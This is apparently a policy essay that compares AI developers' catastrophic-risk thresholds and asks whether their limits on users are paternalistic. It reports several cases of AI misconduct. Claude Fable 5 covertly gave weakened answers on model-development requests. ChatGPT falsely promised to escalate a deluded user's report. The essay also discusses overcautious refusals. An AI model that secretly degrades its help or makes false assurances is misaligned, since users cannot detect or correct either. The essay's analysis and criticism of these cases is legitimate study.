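| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Chemical or biological attack | Catastrophic, no figure | None stated |
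| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | Chemical or biological attack | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023, as an example |
| Google, CBRN, critical | Low to medium resourced actors | CBRN attack | Severe, no figure | No generative AI |
| Google, CBRN, tracked | Low to medium resourced actors | CBRN attack | Significant but not severe, no figure | No generative AI |
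| Google, cyber, critical | Not described | High-impact cyberattack | Severe, no figure | No generative AI |

The baseline in the last column can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose that groups of 100 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory exercise. Five succeed with the tools of 2021. Nine succeed with everything on today's internet except generative AI, because more papers and instructional videos are now available. Fourteen succeed with the best AI models of 2023, and 26 with the new model. Suppose a developer counts 15 extra successes as meaningful uplift. The new model adds 21 successes to the first baseline and 17 to the second, so it crosses the threshold against both. It adds only 12 to the third, so it does not cross. A user's access to the same model could therefore depend on which baseline the developer chose. These figures are invented, and Anthropic mentions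 2023 only in connection with novel weapons.

The choice of baseline doesn't change who would be harmed. A pandemic would kill the same people whether or not the attacker needed the latest model. Keeping an old baseline makes some sense, because developers who compared each model only with the one before it could go from harmless to very dangerous in small steps without ever crossing a threshold. But an old baseline also means that an ability can count as "net new" for OpenAI in 2026 when half a dozen chatbots already have it. The comparison also gets harder to make every year, because beginners who have never learned anything from a chatbot are becoming difficult to find.

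### The law's lower line

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set much lower floors than OpenAI does: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, OpenAI's floor for deaths and injuries is 40 times as high, and if "hundreds of billions" means two hundred billion, its floor for economic damage is 200 times as high. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under either law but would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Google gives no figure for "significant" harm, so outsiders can't tell whether the attack would qualify.

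The companies deal with the mismatch by keeping two sets of definitions. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition of "catastrophic risk" in its scaling policy and handles California's requirements in a separate document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California's law and the EU's AI Act in mind, warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. According to a news summary, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the newer framework sets the threshold for systemic risk at more than 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in property damage from a single incident.

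The words "single incident" exclude nearly all the harm that users do to themselves, however much of it there is, because fifty-one people who injure themselves on fifty-one separate occasions do not make one incident. OpenAI's larger minimum, in the thousands, has no such wording, so readers have to infer the same limit from the terrorism and pandemics named beside the thresholds.

None of this requires a developer to lower its capability thresholds to match the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because California lets each company choose its own thresholds. A model could create a risk that the law defines as catastrophic and still fall below every threshold its developer has published. The developer would still have to address that risk under its compliance document, but someone who read only the better-known framework would not find the risk covered.

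### Are novices also being kept safe from themselves?

On the developers' stated grounds, these thresholds protect members of the public, and a user's consent would change nothing. But the developers may also mean to keep beginners from accidentally killing themselves. The best argument for this reading starts from the word "novice". A beginner who handles a dangerous pathogen may well be the first person to catch it. He may not understand what he is risking, which makes him the sort of person a soft paternalist wants to protect. His death would also count towards OpenAI's total like anyone else's.

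The rest of the wording fits this reading badly, because the developers worry more as users become more skilled, and a concern for beginners' safety would have them worry less. OpenAI reserves its Critical level for help to experts and for models that need no human help, and Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a team with doctorates. Novices matter to the developers because there are so many of them. OpenAI describes the whole biological category in terms of expanding access to expertise, and the harm it names at the High level is more likely and more frequent attacks. In the formula from Anterola and colleagues, those are increases in the number of attempts and in the chance that each succeeds.

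The thresholds are also oddly placed for protecting beginners. Confident but mistaken laboratory advice is more dangerous to the person who follows it than good advice, so a developer concerned for that person would first restrict the model that gives mistaken advice. All three companies instead call for stronger safeguards once a model's help is good enough to work. Good advice may injure more beginners overall because more of them would try, but none of the three companies gives this as a reason.

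OpenAI's list of safeguards supports the same conclusion. The company sorts them into protections against malicious users, protections against a misaligned model, and security controls, with no heading for protecting well-meaning users from their own mistakes.

A refusal might nonetheless save a beginner's life, which would be welcome, but the danger to other people is enough to justify the restriction. If an attack would kill 5,000 people including the attacker, it would still kill 4,999 others. The danger to others is also enough to justify the ban on drunk driving.

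Restricting a well-meaning beginner who might start an outbreak by mistake would not be paternalistic, but the harms named in the frameworks are mostly deliberate. OpenAI refers to terror events, Anthropic to deploying weapons, and Google to threat actors. OpenAI's High threshold could also cover careless people, because it refers only to what the model enables someone to create, but the risk listed beside it is terrorism. A developer that refused to help the virology student because she might let a pathogen escape would have a respectable reason, but not the one in its framework. It would also need different evidence, since attempts at biological terrorism are rare, while laboratory mistakes are common and mostly harmless.

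## Which thresholds rest on other grounds?

In a biological attack, one person uses the model and other people get hurt. The thresholds for manipulation and for speeding up AI research cover different kinds of harm. A model that manipulates people may injure the user who is talking to it, and a model that speeds up AI research may put everyone in slightly more danger, even though no user has injured anyone in particular.

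### Google's manipulation threshold

Google has a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people, and this would add expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still early, and warns that the definition may change substantially.

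The people whose beliefs change are the ones interacting with the model, so they may well be its users. Suppose a company builds a retirement-planning chatbot on a frontier model and instructs it to talk customers into putting their savings in a worthless fund. The company and its customers are both using the model, though in different senses, so a developer that shuts the chatbot down protects some users from another. Manipulating users can also harm other people. If a chatbot talks parents out of vaccinating their children during an epidemic, the children and their classmates may fall ill.

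Google classes all of this as misuse, which requires a threat actor. A companion chatbot that made lonely people dependent on it, without anyone intending this, would not clearly count.

### Is it paternalistic?

The case for saying that Google's threshold is not paternalistic has four premises:

1. A restriction is paternalistic only if it limits a person's choices, without consent, for that person's own good.
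2. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, so he has not really consented to what it leads him to do.
3. Protecting someone from another person's wrongdoing is different from protecting him from himself.
4. The threshold applies only where a threat actor could use the model to cause harm on a large scale, so it does not cover one person's unwise decision.

The first premise shortens Dworkin's definition. The third is hard to deny. Police who arrest a swindler are not being paternalistic toward his victims, even though the victims handed over their money willingly. In Feinberg's terms, the retirement chatbot's customers have suffered both a setback and a wrong, because the company got their consent by deceit. Protecting them also isn't "impure" paternalism, as a ban on making cigarettes would be, because smokers know what they are buying and these customers do not.

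The second premise is the weakest. It is true of manipulation, but a model can change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially without manipulating anyone. A very good doctor does this when she persuades her patients to stop smoking. If a safeguard also blocked honest persuasion for being too effective, the developer would be protecting people from arguments they might be glad to have heard. Soft paternalism could not justify that, because a choice based on good arguments is the person's own. So the word "manipulative" in Google's definition has to exclude honest persuasion like the doctor's, and a classifier has to be able to distinguish it from manipulation.

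People can also consent to manipulation in advance. A man who wants to give up gambling might ask a model to play on his fears until he stops. Refusing for his sake would be paternalistic, but Google's threshold is no reason to refuse him, because nobody is misusing the model.

The fourth premise matters less than it seems to. A million swindled pensioners are a bigger problem than one, but in either case the threshold protects users from a swindler rather than from themselves, so it isn't paternalistic towards them.

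### Who decides which influence is illegitimate?

A serious objection to a manipulation threshold is that, under a voluntary framework, the developer decides where persuasion becomes manipulation. People agree that a smallpox outbreak would be bad, but they disagree about religion, diet and who should be president. A company with its own political and commercial interests would be deciding which attempts to change people's minds were acceptable, in conversations with a large part of the public.

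The usual reply is that the developer can judge the method and ignore the message. It can ask whether the chatbot lies, hides who is paying for it, invents a deadline, or targets people who are ill or recently bereaved. The answers don't depend on which candidate the chatbot supports, and fraud law already relies on similar questions. A developer also can't avoid the subject by declining to judge, because the way it trains a model already affects how honest and persuasive the model is.

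This reply works for recognising manipulation, but Google's threshold also requires severe *harm*. Suppose two campaigns use the same dishonest chatbot to win votes for opposing candidates. Both wrong every voter they deceive. To estimate the expected harm, Google would have to either judge how bad each candidate's victory would be, which means taking sides, or count the deception itself as a harm and find a way to add it up. It has not published a method for either. The harm from financial fraud and false medical advice is much easier to measure, because one can count the money lost and the deaths.

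Google recommends only moderately strong security for a model at this level because it expects the harm to develop more slowly than in its other scenarios and thinks society can defend itself. This reasoning seems right but incomplete. People can answer a lie, unlike a virus, with warnings and argument, but only if they notice the lie.

### OpenAI tracked persuasion and then stopped

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a persuasion category with four levels, each defined by comparison with human persuaders. OpenAI (2023) rated a model Low if its writing was about as persuasive as a poor-quality article, Medium if it matched a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person, High if it matched a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The main worry was that a model could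 produce strong persuasion, which normally takes a lot of human effort, at almost no cost. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place.

These levels covered all persuasion, honest or not. OpenAI's explanation of the Medium level listed get-out-the-vote campaigns together with scams, so a developer could have held back a model for being good at getting people to vote. The objection about illegitimate influence is therefore stronger against this threshold than against Google's.

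OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks did not fit its five criteria for inclusion, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It said it would deal with the rest through other measures, including its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

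OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. It may have been the size of the harm. A scam that took $2,000 from each victim would need 100 million victims to do $200 billion of damage, and a stolen election might not kill anyone. But in 2023 OpenAI had described persuasion at the Critical level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, and it is hard to see how the harm from such a weapon could fall short of severe sixteen months later. Perhaps OpenAI had come to doubt that any model would be that persuasive, or that anyone could measure it, and either would have been a better explanation than the one it gave.

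Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework as a whole divided safety experts, several of whom praised OpenAI for publishing an update voluntarily. A critic can accept that much of the response to persuasion risks has to come from society and still find this a poor reason to drop the category. Pandemics need a response from society too, and OpenAI's framework lists better public policy and pandemic preparedness alongside its biological safeguards. OpenAI could also have moved persuasion to its list of research categories, which covers abilities that do not meet its criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to that list but left persuasion off.

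Users still face restrictions after OpenAI dropped the threshold. Its limits on political campaigning apply however persuasive the model is, so they may affect an honest campaigner more than a threshold would have. OpenAI mainly gave up its own obligation to measure how persuasive each new model was and to hold back any that scored too high.

By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among the four risks that companies following its safety chapter must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The concern is attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially through long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Asking whether people can detect the influence puts the focus on method, which avoids some of the political difficulty.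 OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, so it still has to assess manipulation even though its Preparedness Framework no longer requires it.

Anthropic's scaling policy has no manipulation threshold, but the company tests for related problems. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which covers the safety of the two models, has sections on influence campaigns and election integrity.

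### Thresholds for automated AI research

All three companies have thresholds for models that can do AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

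Google has one level for models that have already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It has a higher level for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic's threshold extends beyond AI to any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. It applies to models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, excellent research teams in such fields.

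The companies name three dangers. New abilities and risks might appear faster than anyone could find and control them, which is OpenAI's main concern at its Critical threshold. AI systems with dangerous goals might use their role in research to escape human control, and the balance of power might shift. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the example of an authoritarian regime that turns a lead in AI into a lead in warfare and surveillance. Anthropic thinks more could be at stake here than in any of its other threat models, but its staff could not agree on a probability.

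These thresholds mostly restrict the developers, so users have little reason to complain of paternalism. At High, OpenAI's framework requires the company to improve its security, but not to limit what users may ask. At Critical, OpenAI has to stop further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. Google does require safeguards on release, but also on risky uses of the model inside the company.

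It is also hard to tell whether a model has reached such a threshold. In February, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one of its test suites, just above the cutoff of 0.6. A score below the cutoff would have let Anthropic rule out that the model had the skills of an entry-level researcher. But none of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed thought it more likely than not that the model could replace such a researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

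### Can a diffuse risk count as harm to others?

If a developer restricted users on this ground, it would not be for the users' own good, because the danger is to everyone. It is harder to say whether that danger is definite enough to count as harm to others.

A threshold can protect other people even if nobody can name the victims in advance, as with a future pandemic, and even if each user adds only a little to the harm. Limits on car exhaust protect people because the fumes from millions of cars hurt them, though one car's exhaust does no measurable harm. Faster AI research could work in the same way, with each improved training method slightly shortening the time that safety researchers and governments have to prepare.

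But more exhaust clearly makes the air worse, while it is much less clear that faster AI research makes the world more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges this in its Risk Report. It says that acceleration may increase risk by leaving less time to study moderately capable models, improve safeguards and pass laws, but may also reduce risk by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic adds that powerful AI might be safer if it arrived while developers still used something like today's training methods, and before computer hardware became extremely plentiful. If nobody knows whether helping a researcher raises or lowers the danger, refusing to help her does not prevent any definite risk of harm to others.

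Someone always loses when the balance of power shifts, but a company overtaken by a better competitor has no more claim to protection than the losers in Mill's competitive examination. People who suffer conquest or constant surveillance do have a claim, but it is against those who conquer and spy on them. The engineer who made a training run more efficient is separated from those harms by several steps and several other people's decisions.

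The argument is strongest when it applies only to developers with poor safeguards. Helping such a developer build a very dangerous model puts other people at risk, much as selling explosives to a firm that stores them next to a school does. That risk is not a reason to refuse everyone who works on the same technical problem.

### Claude Fable 5 and the charge of self-interest

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a limit on helping users develop frontier language models. The limit covered work such as building systems for a model's initial training, spreading that training over many computers, and designing specialised chips. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original system card as quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

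No capability threshold required this limit. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, was not close to replacing the company's research staff and had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic's stated reason was that it feared speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, and that a technical limit would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms.

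Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its market. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote that the policy lent weight to the view that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, which would keep advancing the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, was concerned for people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Understanding AI, in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, inferred that Anthropic was really worried about rivals, especially in China.

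Some evidence supports the commercial reading. One heading in the system card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", and Goldman notes that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. But Anthropic had published its concern about acceleration four months earlier, along with a thorough account of the reasons to doubt it, which would be unusual if the concern were a pretext. A company that feared both careless rivals and successful ones would have adopted the same limit, so the limit itself is weak evidence of motive.

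How Anthropic treated a competitor with equally good safeguards would be more revealing. The safety argument implies that such a competitor should get help. The system card describes Anthropic's terms as prohibiting building competing models, with no mention of how safe those models are. Verifying a rival's safeguards would be difficult, but Anthropic could at least say what evidence it would accept.

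Howard's objection applies whatever the motive, because if faster progress is dangerous, Anthropic's own progress is too. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that its models were speeding up its own AI development but did not believe this was a risk. That belief is consistent with treating faster progress as dangerous only if Anthropic is considerably more careful than the developers it refuses to help. It may well be, but this is Anthropic's assessment of itself.

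### Why hiding the limit was a separate wrong

At first, users could not tell when the limit applied. Fable 5 openly passed flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model, but for language model development it gave a weakened answer itself. Anthropic planned to weaken these answers by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. The policy was public, on page 13 of a 319-page document.

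The protests began within hours. The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible. Flagged requests now go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limit. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, and so release the model quickly with very few false positives.

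That is an advantage, and the company warned that the visible version might flag more harmless requests. But a false positive is much worse when hidden. Suppose the limit wrongly flags a request from a graduate student who is training a small model to study why larger ones lie. If Fable 5 openly declines, she loses a few minutes and tries another model. If it gives her a subtly worse design, she may lose a month, decide that her idea was wrong, and publish that conclusion. She can't report the error because she doesn't know it happened.

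Like a refusal, a deliberately weakened answer withholds help that the developer may have had no duty to give. But if the answer is presented as an ordinary one, it also gives the user a false belief and lets her act on it. This deception is wrong even if Anthropic was entirely right to limit this kind of work. It is a tiny version of something close to what Google's manipulation threshold covers, where a model changes what people believe and do in a way they cannot detect.

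Making the limit visible ended the deception but not the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. That is a separate objection, and it has to be judged by the argument about diffuse risk.

Deception is sometimes acceptable. Few people would object if a model secretly gave a useless answer to someone who was plainly trying to build a biological weapon. The weapon could do enormous harm, and its builder would have no right to the truth. But a person building a training system for a language model is usually doing lawful work, and Anthropic itself was unsure whether such work made the world more or less dangerous.

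## Where do developers protect users from themselves?

Developers restrict some users for those users' own good, but they put these rules outside their frontier frameworks. OpenAI's are mostly in its Model Spec and a series of posts about mental health and teenagers. Anthropic notes in its scaling policy that catastrophic risks are not its only concern, and it leaves the others to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

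In the Model Spec, OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can turn it off. The table lists the rules that matter most for users' own welfare, as they appear in the October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). A "business customer" is a company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models.

| Subject of the rule | Level | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, delusions and mania | Root | Nobody |
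| Relationships between users and the chatbot | Root | Nobody |
| Imminent physical danger | Root | Nobody |
| Help with illegal activities | Root | Nobody |
| Erotica and gore | System | OpenAI |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | Developer | OpenAI or a business customer |
| Support in conversations about mental health | User | OpenAI, a business customer or the user |

The levels help to separate soft from hard paternalism. A soft rule needs some way to exempt people whose choice is informed and voluntary, but no user can switch off a root rule, however much she knows. A root rule may still be soft if it applies only to people in a crisis, though a lot then depends on how well the model recognises a crisis.

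### What the developers say against paternalism

OpenAI has a fifth level for guidelines that context can override implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at this level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which include minimising harm and facilitating human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, although OpenAI now puts less emphasis on physical harm when it explains what root rules are for. According to the new text, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out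 that he may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of his regret as a decision he has already made. This is close to Mill's distinction between warning an adult and compelling him.

Anthropic takes a similar position in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only them, Claude has to weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and Anthropic thinks it should generally favour autonomy. The constitution treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, but it also warns against encouraging isolation or unhealthy habits. Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits using Claude to promote suicide or self-harm.

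Both companies therefore reject hard paternalism as a general approach, but OpenAI's individual rules don't always fit that position.

### Suicide, delusions and mania

Under the root rule on self-harm, a user who asks for painless ways to die gets sympathy and a crisis line number, but no methods. The rule also covers users who only hint that they may be in danger. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has lost his job, can't pay his rent and asks where to buy a rope. The model should express concern for his safety instead of telling him where to buy one.

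Soft paternalism supports this rule well for people in a crisis, because the wish to die often passes. But the rule has no exception for an adult whose decision is informed and settled, such as a terminally ill patient in a country where assisted dying is legal. For her, the refusal works like hard paternalism. OpenAI can still defend it as soft paternalism, since a chatbot can't reliably tell her apart from someone who will feel differently next week. That person may die if the chatbot wrongly helps him, while a patient it wrongly refuses can still go to her doctor. This seems to me enough to justify a blunt rule, though the justification would be weaker if chatbots could check, as doctors do, whether a patient's decision is informed and settled.

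The example for mania is less extreme. A user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The model should suggest rest and a talk with a professional or someone he trusts, and should not look for flights. He is in much the same position as Feinberg's drunk man, and if he still wants to go after a good night's sleep, a soft paternalist would let him. But some people who are sleepless and elated are just excited about a holiday. OpenAI tells its models not to diagnose anyone in conversations about mental health, yet to follow the mania example they must make a judgement very close to a diagnosis.

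With delusions, the rule mostly limits what the model itself may say. If a user believes that newscasters can read his thoughts, the model should acknowledge how he feels without agreeing that they can. This is hardly paternalistic, because nobody is entitled to have a falsehood confirmed. Confirming a delusion can also be very harmful. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks needed protection from a defective product at least as much as from his own choices. When he realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation within OpenAI.

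OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to improve how its models respond in these conversations. The update reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In conversations that showed signs of psychosis or mania, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standard rose from 27% to 92%, according to heise's *ChatGPT*. These figures measure the chatbot's responses, so they don't show how many people were better off afterwards.

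### Emotional reliance

OpenAI forbids its models to have any relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human relationships. A model may be warm to someone who feels lonely, but it may not start flirting with him or suggest that it understands him better than anyone else could. If a user asks whether she should break up with her boyfriend, the model should help her think it through and leave the decision to her.

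Much of this restricts the company's product more than its users. A chatbot that flatters lonely people into talking to it for longer exploits them, so preventing this is no more paternalistic than preventing fraud. But the rule also applies to an adult who, after careful thought, prefers a chatbot's company to other people's. He has not been deceived, he harms nobody, and he can't switch the rule off. For him, the rule is hard paternalism, though it is mild because he can still talk to the chatbot as much as he likes.

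OpenAI could reply that the reliance may have produced this preference, in which case it is not fully his own. This is sometimes true, but it is a dangerous argument to apply to everyone. People also come to prefer solitude, religious life or demanding work partly because of how they have spent their time, and others don't usually conclude that they need protection from those preferences.

### Medical advice, eating disorders and drugs

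OpenAI's default for medical questions is to give information but not the definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. If a user says she gets dizzy when she stands up, the model should tell her that the usual cause is a temporary fall in blood pressure and explain when to see a doctor, but it should not diagnose her. Withholding a diagnosis is sensible whatever one thinks of paternalism, because the model has not examined her. Explaining the risks also helps her make an informed choice, which is what a soft paternalist wants.

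A business customer can switch this rule off but the patient can't, so a hospital could get firmer advice for its staff than an equally knowledgeable patient could get for herself. The reason may be OpenAI's welfare more than hers, since one of the Model Spec's three goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Insofar as the rule serves that goal, it is no more paternalistic than the rules in Feinberg's factory.

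Rules on physical danger can also go further than a warning. When a first-time user points to a chainsaw on a video call and asks how it works, OpenAI's preferred answer recommends professional guidance without explaining how the chainsaw works. Yet OpenAI marks a similar answer as unhelpful when the user is chopping vegetables. The difference in risk justifies more caution with the chainsaw, but a soft paternalist would still explain how to use it safely after confirming that the user understood the danger.

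In OpenAI's example on eating disorders, a user who asks how to starve herself without others noticing should get sympathy and healthier alternatives. OpenAI places the example under a rule that users can switch off, but the root rule on self-harm would presumably still apply. The case for soft paternalism is strong here because the illness affects the judgement she would use to consent. It would be much weaker for a healthy adult who wanted advice on an ordinary fast.

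OpenAI's root rule on illegal activities requires the model to refuse once a user shows illegal intent, whether or not anyone is likely to be hurt. The model therefore refuses to help an adult buy an illegal drug for himself because the purchase is against the law, and the rule may have no paternalistic purpose. OpenAI also tells the model never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. This spares users an interrogation, but it also rules out the questions a soft paternalist would ask before letting someone cross the unsafe bridge.

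### Children and teenagers

Limits for minors need much less justification than limits for adults, as both Mill and soft paternalists accept. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. The model takes extra care with these users on subjects including suicide, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities and substances, disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. One principle is to treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults.

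In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, describes tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content, and a ban on suggesting that the chatbot has feelings for the user. Parents with linked accounts can block access at set times and receive alerts about some dangers, but cannot read the conversations. In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that excluding teenagers from AI would leave them less prepared for adulthood, as excluding an earlier generation from the internet would have done.

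These protections work only if OpenAI knows which users are teenagers, and it relies partly on software that predicts a user's age. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager is subject to limits meant to protect teenagers until he proves his age. Reducing these errors may require more personal information. Tech Policy Press notes that OpenAI openly describes safety and privacy as in tension, and that people have used child safety to attack privacy before.

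Identifying minors can also give adults more freedom, because a company that can't tell adults from children has to either restrict adults or expose children to adult content. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI reported that many users wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings.

Adults can also choose some protection for themselves. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adult users designate a trusted contact. If a user asks the company in advance to alert a friend in a crisis, the alert is not paternalistic, because the user agreed to it.

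### The pressure for stronger rules

Families have filed several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT coached teenagers to take their own lives or failed to respond properly when they were suicidal. OpenAI denied the allegations in the suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*, a news report. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported that month. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted with suicide or violence. OpenAI replies that its protections for young users lead the industry.

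People who oppose paternalism can still support these suits. Customers have not consented to the real risk if a company tells them that an unsafe product is safe, and the allegations about violence also concern people who never used the product. But a company that has lost such a case, or fears losing one, may restrict everybody, including adults who know the risks.

Legislators have mostly started with measures to inform users and respond to crises. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and to remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. A New York law requires companion chatbots to remind all users regularly that they are not talking to a human. Such a reminder interferes very little with an adult, and Mill would not have objected to it.

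Critics want developers to do more to protect users. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 after tests with more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but testers triggered no alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents. This is good evidence that the alerts did not work as parents would expect, and it supports fixing them more clearly than it supports new limits.

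Elgan wants adults to get the teenage protections too, and argues that OpenAI has admitted it can switch off harmful features whenever it likes. His argument is persuasive for some features, such as a chatbot claiming to love its user, because adults would lose little without them and might be spared a false belief. It fails for limits on dangerous activities, because adults are entitled to take risks that 14-year-olds are not, such as free-climbing a cliff.

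### Have these rules entered the capability thresholds?

A critic might accept all of this and still worry that developers, who first justified restricting users by pointing to pandemics and terrorism, could gradually use the same frameworks to protect adults from themselves. This could happen in several ways, and the relevance of the documents differs for each.

The simplest way to protect users from themselves would be to lower the amount of harm that counts as severe. OpenAI's minimum for deaths and grave injuries is still in the thousands, though its planned rewrite could change that. Google added a lower level in April, but only for smaller attacks with the same kinds of weapons.

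OpenAI could also add mental health to its tracked categories. None of the framework's three tracked categories or five research categories covers it now. The framework mentions emotional well-being only in the note explaining why OpenAI dropped persuasion, as something the company studies outside the framework. OpenAI does include the subject in its tests for new models, and in October 2025 it published baseline safety evaluations that cover mental health and emotional reliance, but no capability threshold depends on them.

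The best evidence of drift in this direction is a December 2025 post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertising for a new Head of Preparedness. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* reports that he mentioned models' effect on mental health alongside their growing ability to find security flaws. But the job listing described the work in the framework's usual terms, as preparing for abilities that create new risks of severe harm. Altman may have wanted a broader job than the listing described, or he may just have been naming two problems on his mind. A year later, OpenAI had not changed the tracked categories.

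Safety classifiers could mix the two purposes even if nobody changed a framework. In March 2026, OpenAI released rules for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for a general safety model called gpt-oss-safeguard (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*). The same model can therefore enforce very different rules. This is harmless as long as the rules stay separate and a blocked user can find out which one applied.

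It would be more worrying if a flag raised for one purpose affected requests of another kind, for example if a user's conversation about suicide led a model to refuse his later questions about chemistry. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI describes this measure only in connection with misuse and attempts to get round safeguards, so there is no evidence that conversations about suicide trigger it.

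The word "safety" now covers both protecting users from themselves and protecting other people. OpenAI's overview of Astra begins with the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity and ends with boundaries for users under 18. The company's *Safety* news page lists both new protections for teenagers and a system for stopping AI workloads. The shared label doesn't change any threshold, but a user who hears only that the model declined "for safety" can't tell whether the company is worried about him or about other people.

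### Should harm to many users count as a frontier risk?

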